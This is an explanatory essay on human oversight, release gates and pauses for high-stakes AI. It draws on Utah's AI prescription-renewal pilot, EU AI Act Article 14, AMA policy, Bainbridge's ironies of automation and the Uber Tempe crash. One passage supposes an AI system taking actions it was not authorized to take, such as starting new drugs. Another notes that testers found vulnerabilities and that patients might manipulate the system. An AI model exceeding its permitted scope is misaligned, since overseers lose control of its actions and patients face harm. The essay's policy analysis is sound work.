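# Human oversight and pausing of AI deployments when public health or safety is at stake

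## What human oversight, release gates and pauses are

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. A pause is a blunter measure that delays, restricts or stops the system itself. Researchers have studied how people supervise machines for decades, mostly in aviation, nuclear power and industry. They now study AI too, because hospitals, vehicle operators and online platforms give software tasks in which a mistake can injure or kill. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't settle what an overseer's daily work should be.

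*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight in which people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm rarer or milder, so even a conscientious sign-off counts for little if it never changes an outcome.

### Where a person can stand

A company called Doctronic is testing a system in Utah that renews prescriptions. A patient running low on blood-pressure tablets opens a website, proves her identity, photographs the label on her old bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The software checks her answers against clinical guidelines and a database of dispensed drugs, then either sends a renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

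The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has a licensed physician review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. This is human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person must approve each output before it takes effect.

For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians check every one afterwards. This comes close to a human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. How close depends on how soon the physician checks. Within the hour, the physician can still call the pharmacy, but after a week the patient will already have taken some of the tablets. In a letter to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional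 Licensing promises review "soon after" the prescription goes out but does not give a number of hours.

From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. They have at most a one in ten chance of seeing any given wrong renewal, so the monthly review is meant to check whether the system as a whole is doing well enough to continue, not to protect individual patients. Institutional oversight means that an organisation sets a system's limits, reviews its overall results and can stop it.

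Older documents use the terms more loosely. The law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* quotes guidelines in which a human in the loop need only be able to intervene in every decision cycle. The firm adds that in many cases even this is not possible or necessarily desirable. Much of the disagreement about "keeping a human in the loop" arises because some people mean that a human can intervene, while others mean that a human must approve.

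Requiring a clinician to approve every prescription renewal may be a less strict safeguard than it sounds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that covering clinicians in ordinary primary care often work through queues of refill requests with limited review of recent laboratory results or blood pressure, though it concedes that national data on how carefully clinicians look are scarce. A machine that is usually right adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Gaube and colleagues warn of something worse, an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means of doing it. An overseer needs the relevant information in time, the skill to interpret it, and the authority to act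 on it.

### What makes a system high-stakes

A high-stakes system is one whose errors can cause death, serious injury or harm to many people at once. Whether a system is high-stakes depends on how bad its errors can be, whether anyone can undo them, and how many people they affect.

Severity can differ from drug to drug within the same system. Utah's list of about 190 permitted medicines leaves out controlled substances, injectables and anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not for antihistamines, it proposed a set of questions about bleeding before every refill, with any worrying answer going to a physician.

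Whether a mistake can be reversed is a separate consideration. A patient who gets another month of an allergy tablet she no longer needs can stop taking it, but a later review cannot undo a brain bleed in a patient whose blood thinner should have been stopped.

The stakes also depend on how many people are exposed. A flaw in software recurs for every patient whose case fits it, wherever the software runs and possibly all on the same day, whereas a careless doctor endangers only their own patients. A system can therefore be high-stakes even if each of its errors is fairly mild, and an error rate that would be tolerable in one clinician may not be tolerable in a product.

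### Where the harm comes from

A safeguard against one source of harm can be useless against another. The system itself can make an error, such as renewing a drug that the patient should stop. A person can also misuse the system, which may be working as designed. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) mentions both the risk that the system misses a warning sign and the risk that a patient with an addiction manipulates it to get drugs.

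Good results with honest patients are weak evidence of how a system will handle dishonest ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, notes that outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, and also that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". Both statements can be true. Defences against misuse, such as identity checks and a ban on controlled substances, apply before any physician reads the file.

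The remaining source is unauthorized action by the system itself. Doctronic's software may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. If a system did so anyway, with no error in its medical reasoning and no patient tricking it, a physician who approves renewals would find out only if the action passed through the approval queue. The protections against this are a technical limit on what the software can access and a log that someone reads. The problem grows with agentic systems, which act autonomously over many steps. Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight is feasible once several such systems interact.

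### From testing to withdrawal

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, a vehicle operator or an online platform. Sometimes one company is both, as Doctronic is in Utah.

A deployment begins with testing. Doctronic compared its system with clinicians on 500 urgent-care video and chat consultations and found that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. The company ran this study itself, and urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days. The result is therefore a much stronger reason to begin under supervision than to do without it.

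A release gate is a decision point that a system may pass only if stated conditions are met. Gates work well with staged release, in which the developer or deployer starts with a small or supervised group and widens it as results come in. The move from 250 closely checked patients to the next 1,000 is a gate of this kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic agreed on what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but they put no pass mark in the contract, so officials must rely largely on their own judgment when deciding whether to move on.

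Someone has to keep monitoring a system after its release. Doctronic must report monthly on how many renewals its system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, what users complained about and any bad health outcomes it learns of. Monitoring should also look for drift, a change in a system's performance because patients, equipment, users or conditions have changed. Drift can happen even if the software hasn't changed since it passed its tests. For example, if the early patients were 40 and took one tablet a day, and later patients are 80 and take nine, the test results no longer describe how the system performs.

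Monitoring is of little use if nobody has decided which results would call for action. A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to hold, restrict or suspend a system. An example is "We will suspend renewals if physicians reject more than one in twenty in any month." A statement like "We will respond appropriately to safety concerns" is too vague to be a trigger, because it doesn't specify which concerns or what response.

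### What each party can stop

The words for stopping an AI system matter because each kind of stop affects different people. A hold delays a system's release. Nobody loses a service they already had, but people the system would have helped have to keep waiting. A suspension temporarily stops a system already in use. It needs a fallback, since patients who relied on a website for their tablets still need them while it is down. A withdrawal is the lasting removal of a system or version, including a return to an earlier version.

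Pausing training, the process by which a developer makes a model, stops the next model from becoming more capable but does not affect the model that is already renewing prescriptions. Suspending the prescription service would not slow development of the next model. The case for a training pause is strongest when the danger comes from what a model is able to do, even in the laboratory before its release. Some AI laboratories therefore set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards.

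Only the developer can pause training. It can also hold a release, and if the system runs on the developer's servers, it can withdraw a version from everyone at once. It cannot recall copies of a model that others have downloaded.

A deployer's powers are narrower but often quicker to use. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist can override a single wrong report, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. None of them can switch it off at other hospitals. In Utah, the developer and deployer are the same company, so no separate deployer can object, but pharmacists can send any renewal to a physician and patients can ask for a physician at any point.

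Regulators can refuse permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Either the state or Doctronic may end the Utah agreement at any time and for any reason, and according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy retains "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the trial if it misses its safety benchmarks. Termination removes the company's protection from the ordinary rules but does not itself shut the system down, which would depend on enforcing those rules. Regulators may also leave their powers unused. As the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

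### When a reviewer helps

Whether a reviewer makes patients safer is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that the system errs at rate *e*. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of its errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The final error rate is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand term is what slips past the reviewer. The right-hand term is what the reviewer breaks.

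If a system decides 10,000 renewals and errs 2% of the time, 200 decisions are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors corrects 160 and misses 40. But the same reviewer also checks the 9,800 correct decisions, and the total number of errors after review depends heavily on how many of those the reviewer wrongly changes.

| Correct outputs wrongly overturned (*f*) | Machine errors missed | Errors the reviewer adds | Final error rate |
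|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0.40% |
| 1% | 40 | 98 | 1.38% |
| about 1.6% | 40 | 160 | 2.00% |
| 2% | 40 | 196 | 2.36% |

The reviewer does net harm once *f* exceeds *ec*/(1 − *e*), here only about 1.6%. This threshold falls as the system improves. If the system errs only 0.2% of the time and the reviewer still catches 80% of its errors, the threshold is about 0.16%. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 1% of correct outputs would therefore reduce errors with the old system but raise the final error rate roughly fivefold with the new one.

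The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they almost never are. Wrongly refusing a renewal may lead only to a phone call, while wrongly approving a blood thinner may kill the patient. If each of the machine's errors does ten times the harm of each error that the reviewer adds, the break-even point in the example rises tenfold, to about 16%, and review looks worthwhile again. But refusals also cause harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links some 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing a dose, not just lapsed prescriptions, so it doesn't measure the harm of a single refusal, but it does rule out treating that harm as zero.

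The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed. A tired reviewer who has just seen several hundred correct renewals in a row presumably catches fewer errors than a fresh one, and a reviewer who fears blame may overturn more decisions.

### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some want a person to approve every high-stakes decision. Utah's medical licensing board leaned that way when it asked the state to suspend the trial. The board held that renewals require clinical reassessment, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Others think a lone reviewer is too weak a safeguard and would rely on institutions that set limits, watch the overall results and can shut the system off. A third group would drop human checks wherever the machine is safer. That view comes naturally to Doctronic's co-founder Adam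 Oskowitz, who calls his system "infinitely safer than a human doctor" in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A fourth group would hold back any high-stakes system until its developer has shown that it is safe.

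## The case for a person in every high-stakes decision

Utah's medical board wanted a clinician to reassess each patient before a prescription renewal. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, takes a similar position on medicine as a whole. Its chief executive, John Whyte, has said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

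People who hold this view make five arguments, often combining several. Each argument rests on a different premise, and only some depend on the reviewer catching mistakes.

### A second opinion

The most familiar argument is that people and machines make different mistakes, so one can catch the other's. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux gives the example of software that looks for cancer in lung scans. The software will sometimes misread a scan, so a radiologist or oncologist should look at it too.

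Suppose the software misreads 2% of scans, a radiologist also misreads 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will then be wrong on only 4 scans in 10,000. But the software and the radiologist may misread the same scans, because the tumour is tiny or the image is blurred. If the radiologist misreads half of the scans that the software misreads, both will be wrong on 100 in 10,000. The argument for human review therefore depends on the reviewer often being right when the software is wrong, which good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee.

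The reviewer must also know when to overrule the software, because a reviewer who always defers to it adds nothing, and one who never does loses the benefit of whatever the software does better.

A person who sees the software's answer first gives a less independent second opinion. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a courtroom remedy in which a judge would have to write down her reasoning before seeing a defendant's computed risk score. If her reasoning and the score diverged, the system would prompt her to reconcile them. This takes time, and it only works if the person could have reached a judgment alone. A radiologist can't give a second opinion on patterns in images that no human eye can see, and Htin points out that hospitals may buy a tool precisely because it finds such patterns.

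### What the data leave out

A person may also know something that is missing from the machine's data. A clinician writing for Advisory Board (2026) recalls moments in intensive care of sensing by instinct that a patient was in trouble when the AI's data looked stable.

The argument from context holds only if the software lacks a fact that matters, the reviewer is in a position to notice it, and acting on such impressions helps more often than it misleads. A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient has turned grey, but a physician checking an online prescription renewal sees mostly the same typed answers the software received, unless she calls the patient. The argument is therefore much stronger for some reviewers than for others. It is also hard to measure from memory how often these impressions help, because clinicians will remember a hunch that saved a patient better than the ones that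 came to nothing.

Some of the missing context is what the patient wants. A framework that the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published in August 2026 keeps physicians responsible for decisions that reflect the patient's goals and circumstances, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Someone with advanced cancer may prefer fewer days in hospital to a few more weeks of life. Software could also ask about that preference, but only if someone thought to include the question.

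### Petrov and the missile warning

The classic example of both arguments is from 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false and reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov later explained that he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

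The episode shows that a person can use knowledge a machine lacks to catch its error when millions of lives may be at stake. This single case is enough to disprove the claim that human judgment never adds anything.

The Petrov case doesn't show how often human judgment helps. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have had the same perfect record as Petrov. We don't know how often officers in his position would have dismissed a real attack, and we'd need to know that, as well as how often they would recognize a false alarm, before calling the human check a good one. We also remember Petrov because he was right, so his case may not be typical.

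Petrov's job was also unusual. He faced a single shocking alarm that he could hardly have accepted out of habit, whereas most people who review AI see a long run of outputs that look fine. He also did not control the missiles, and his superiors in the chain of command could have disagreed with him.

### One flaw, many patients

Another reason to want people in the process is that a single software flaw can affect every patient a model treats. Consider 10,000 patients whose doctors each have an independent 1% chance of making a serious error. About 100 patients will suffer one, and the number will rarely be far from that. Suppose instead that a single model treats all 10,000 and has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that affects everyone. The expected number of errors is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. A health service can cope with 100 scattered errors far more easily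 than with 10,000 on the same day.

Reviewers can interrupt such a failure if they don't all share the model's blind spot. They also need a way to report what they see, or each will correct one odd case and move on.

The argument doesn't clearly require a person in *every* decision. Suppose a flaw affects 200 patients, and physicians check a random 5% of cases and notice half of the errors they check. They would have a more than 99% chance of noticing the flaw at least once, but about 195 patients would still receive the wrong decision. If equally fallible physicians checked every case beforehand, they would protect about 100 patients. The argument supports human approval of every decision only where the first few hundred injuries would be intolerable or irreversible.

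### Someone to answer for it

The Advisory Board clinician also argues that accountability can't be automated, because someone has to answer when the algorithm is "confident and wrong". Ali Shah, who leads work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, makes the point more broadly in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast. He thinks people who rely on a bank or hospital expect somebody there to have helped make the decision, and that this expectation is part of what we owe each other.

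Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* reports that a World Health Organization survey in its European region found that fewer than one in ten countries had standards for who is liable when an AI system errs. Making a named doctor responsible for each decision quickly fills this gap in liability standards.

But the argument only works if the named person had real control. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a failure in the technology. Htin's example is the self-driving Uber vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin treats the driver's inattention as the predictable result of asking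 someone to watch a system that usually works. That doesn't excuse her entirely, but it is odd to blame only the driver when her employer gave her a job that people do badly.

The AMA itself does not want physicians to take all the blame. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, a panellist describes a long-standing AMA view that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. That will sometimes be the reviewing doctor, but often the hospital that chose the tool or the company that built it. Requiring someone to be accountable therefore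 doesn't settle who that should be, or whether they must approve each case.

### Someone to appeal to

The remaining argument is that if a decision can ruin a patient's health, the patient should be able to appeal to a person with the authority to reverse it. For the appeal to mean anything, the patient has to know that software made the decision and on what grounds, and the appeal has to come before the harm is permanent.

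American legislators have taken this furthest in health insurance. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers from using AI to decide, "wholly or partly", that care isn't medically necessary or appropriate. A qualified human reviewer has to make that finding, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Eight states passed laws in 2026 limiting insurers' ability to rely on AI alone when they deny or reduce coverage, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). The AMA also wants insurers to give physicians and patients the clinical logic, sources and version history of any tool behind a denial, without which a patient would hardly know what to contest.

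The Texas rule applies to refusals. An insurer may still let software approve a claim, presumably because few patients would appeal an approval. Contestability is therefore a reason to have a person make the decisions that people are likely to want to challenge, and to give people a way to reach a person about any other decision. It does little to protect a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, who can't appeal a braking decision.

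### If the reviewer catches nothing

If reviewers add no accuracy, the argument from different errors fails. So does the argument from repeated flaws, since reviewers who don't notice a flaw can't stop it from recurring. Most of the argument from context fails too, though a doctor might still help find out what a patient wants.

Accountability and contestability can survive in a changed form. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists dignity and legitimacy alongside accountability among the values that human oversight can promote, and a patient may reasonably care about these even if the decision would have been the same. But it would be unfair to hold reviewers responsible for errors they cannot detect, so whoever chose to use the system should answer for those errors. And an appeal is worth having only if the person who hears it can do better than the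 routine reviewer, perhaps because the patient has brought new facts.

A reviewer who catches no errors may even do harm by giving people misplaced trust in the system. Laux notes that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and KFF reports recent polling in which more adults were open to medical AI if a person made a final review.

### What Article 14 requires

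The EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to turn these arguments into law. Article 14(1) requires providers, the Act's word for developers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, it must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

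Paragraph 4 covers what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations to a person who then decides;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
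- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The safe state in (e) matters for anything that moves, because stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous, as when a vehicle cuts its engine in the fast lane.

Paragraph 5 is stricter but covers only systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators allowed for exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

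In Article 14 of the EU AI Act, only paragraph 5 requires human approval of each output. The rest of the article allows a person to monitor the system and intervene when needed, where that suits the risk, so the Act doesn't fully endorse requiring a person in every high-stakes decision.

The clause on automation bias is also modest. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still approve a bad recommendation, just as drivers who know that long journeys make people sleepy still get sleepy. Teodorescu and colleagues observe that Article 14 rests on the assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. Laux worries about how companies will show that they comply. A company could give its overseer two pages explaining that errors and bias are bad, then record that it had instructed her. Testing her afterwards to see whether the instructions worked would be slower and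 more expensive.

The Act is in force, but its high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect in July 2026. The duties will now apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, which include triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Before the amendment passed, Laux attributed the planned delay to missing technical standards, which were still needed to spell out how the person required by the Act should reduce the risks.

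### What health organisations ask for

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, calls for people to remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. It also calls for ways to question decisions based on algorithms, and for redress when those decisions do harm. Like most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the guidance does not specify whether control means approving each decision.

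The AMA has considered stricter language. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March called for model legislation declaring that AI will not serve as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". That would rule out the later stages of the Utah trial. In June, delegates told the AMA to press for laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous tools to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician, with auditable data on safety and efficacy. "At the direction of" is looser than "with the approval of", since a doctor could direct a tool to handle all her routine renewals without approving each one. The AMA was firmer on insurance, opposing AI as a substitute for a physician's review of coverage. It also wants these tools audited at least once a year and after any significant change.

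By October the AMA was allowing more room for oversight to change with the evidence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes the central principle of the AMA's voluntary framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". Under that principle, a system with a good enough record could one day work without a doctor approving each output, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent rule that a person must always decide. In November, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, delegates adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. That protection would make overrides more realistic, because doctors aren't free to disagree with the software if they fear being sued for it.

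The AMA represents people whose work these systems could replace, so its support for physician control is weak evidence that such control is safer, and the arguments for it still have to be judged on their merits.

### When skipping the check is negligent

A company that leaves out a human check may also face a claim of negligence. American courts often judge carelessness by the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who set it out in 1947. A party is negligent if

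*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a physician's check costs $5 per renewal, that one renewal in 10,000 would cause a serious injury without it, and that such an injury costs $1 million. The expected loss is $100 per renewal, so a company that saves $5 by skipping the check looks careless.

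But a check prevents only the harm that the reviewer catches, so *B* should be compared with *c* × *P* × *L*, where *c* is again the share of errors caught. In this example, the check is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches more than 5% of errors. A reviewer who catches 3% prevents $3 of harm for $5, before counting any good renewals that she wrongly refuses. The argument is strongest for high-stakes systems because even a poor reviewer can pass this test when the possible loss is very large, although one who catches nothing never can.

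Htin objects that lawmakers require a person to be present without making sure that the person can do the job. If a tool detects what a clinician can't, the burden of verifying its output "effectively approaches infinity", and courts can no longer get sensible guidance from the formula. On this view, a regulator who demands a task that people cannot reliably perform is demanding a breach of duty, because the reviewer will eventually fail and the failure will look careless in hindsight.

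Htin would keep negligence law but change what it requires. A deployer would have to give reviewers a workable role, show them when the system is outside the conditions it was trained for, and train them on its failures as well as its normal operation. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system after release and report serious failures. This is a proposal for what courts should do, and a developer with a bad product could still satisfy parts of it through good paperwork. But a hospital would find it harder to defend itself by pointing out that a doctor had clicked "approve".

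## The case that the safeguard belongs in institutions, not in one reviewer

A doctor's click on "approve" can make a system look supervised when nobody controls it. Advocates of institutional safeguards think this happens often. They argue that requiring a human check lets an organisation use a system it couldn't otherwise defend, because the check seems to address every concern about errors. If the reviewer can't catch those errors, patients and passengers are no safer, and the organisation has less reason to look for a safeguard that works.

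Proponents of institutional safeguards object to policies that only appoint a reviewer, not to people checking machines. Somebody still has to decide which cases the system may handle, how many each reviewer gets, and when to shut the system down. A lone reviewer usually has no say in these decisions.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a plant partly because they think human operators are unreliable, yet the more advanced the automation, the more may depend on the operator.

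Bainbridge begins by noting that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the unusual situations nobody could plan for. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

But operators who only monitor an automated plant no longer get the practice that would prepare them to control it by hand. When experienced operators change a setting manually, they make few adjustments and the plant moves smoothly to the new level, whereas beginners overshoot in both directions. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire mainly by acting and seeing what happens, fades too. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had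 gained through years of manual work, and that later generations would never have those skills.

The operator may also lack a feel for what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time to do this. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job requires more skill than average.

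Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the attention problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

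Bainbridge calls checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, nobody can verify each one as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the plant uses a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for these decisions, it is unclear on what basis a human should reject one.

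Most of her remedies are choices for whoever designs or runs the plant. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure takes only seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If that response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Operators need regular time at the controls or in a simulator. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

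The half-hour limit applies to people waiting for a rare event, so it fits the safety driver of a self-driving car better than a physician who must decide on every prescription renewal. But if 98 of every 100 renewals are fine, the physician is also waiting for a rare event, and has to click through all the others. Bainbridge's argument doesn't show that automation does more harm than good, and commercial flying has become much safer with it.

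### Who takes the blame

Bainbridge explains why the person in charge may fail. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, looks at what happens afterwards. A moral crumple zone is an operator who is blamed for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had given them a misleading control panel, and managers had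 kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident makes headlines at once and someone was visibly at the controls.

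Elish writes about public blame, not about what courts should decide. But misplaced blame also matters for safety, because an organisation that can blame a careless operator is under less pressure to change the system.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a person at the wheel whose job was to prevent such crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

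| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but takes her for a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The software also classifies her as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and never correctly predicts her path |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and leaves the response to the operator |
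| about 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her less hard, so the human check could have worked.

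The investigators also found that Uber had made the operator's job harder and her failure more dangerous. Uber deactivated the Volvo's factory-installed collision warnings and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, without fully replacing them. Uber's software would not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. The company had also cut the crew from two operators to one. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the footage to check whether its staff were watching the road. The NTSB described long spells of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, for which Uber had no effective countermeasures.

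The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of vehicle testing as a contributing factor, along with the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. The state had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and still had none when the investigators finished 20 months after the crash.

The official account of the cause lists the operator's inattention first, but the NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator, and the association of state motor vehicle officials. Replacing only the operator would have left someone else alone in the same car, with the same braking switched off. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking available. These changes kept the human check but made it less likely that one lapse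 of attention would kill someone.

### Justifying the check before relying on it

The researcher Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Gaube and colleagues cite him for the point that people sometimes cannot provide the oversight a policy requires, and to support their own warning about an illusion of control.

If that is right, an institution that wants to use the system should first have to justify both the system and the form of oversight it proposes. It should have to provide evidence that people can do what the oversight plan requires.

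A hospital might want to use software to look for bleeding in head scans, with a radiologist approving each result. Assigning the radiologist would be enough to satisfy a rule that only requires a human in the loop. If the hospital had to justify its oversight, it would first need to find out whether radiologists catch the software's mistakes at the planned pace. It could run a trial on 2,000 old scans, with 50 wrong results planted among them. If the radiologists caught only 15, the hospital would have to slow the work down, change how the software presents its results, or not use the software.

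This approach leaves open whether human review helps. The same trial might show that radiologists catch 48 of the 50, or that they overturn so many correct results that the software would do better alone.

A trial before deployment takes time and money, and patients who would benefit from the software have to wait. A hospital that has already decided to buy might also design an easy trial, so it matters a great deal who judges the evidence. Hospitals usually haven't had to show that their existing procedures would pass such a test, and it would be odd to keep a dangerous procedure because its replacement has to meet more requirements.

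### What an overseer needs

To judge whether a proposed form of oversight will work, one needs to know what makes it work. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as picking out signs of trouble from everything else that is going on. They set three conditions for monitoring and two for stepping in:

- the relevant information is available to the overseer in time;
- the overseer notices it;
- the overseer interprets it correctly;
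- the overseer is able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation;
- an action exists that would reduce the risk and is practical in the circumstances.

Oversight can fail at any one of these. At Three Mile Island, the right information wasn't available. In Tempe, the pedestrian was ahead on the road, but the operator wasn't looking. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which Elish also discusses, was largely a failure of interpretation. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The plane stalled. As its angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, less than five minutes after the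 sensors froze.

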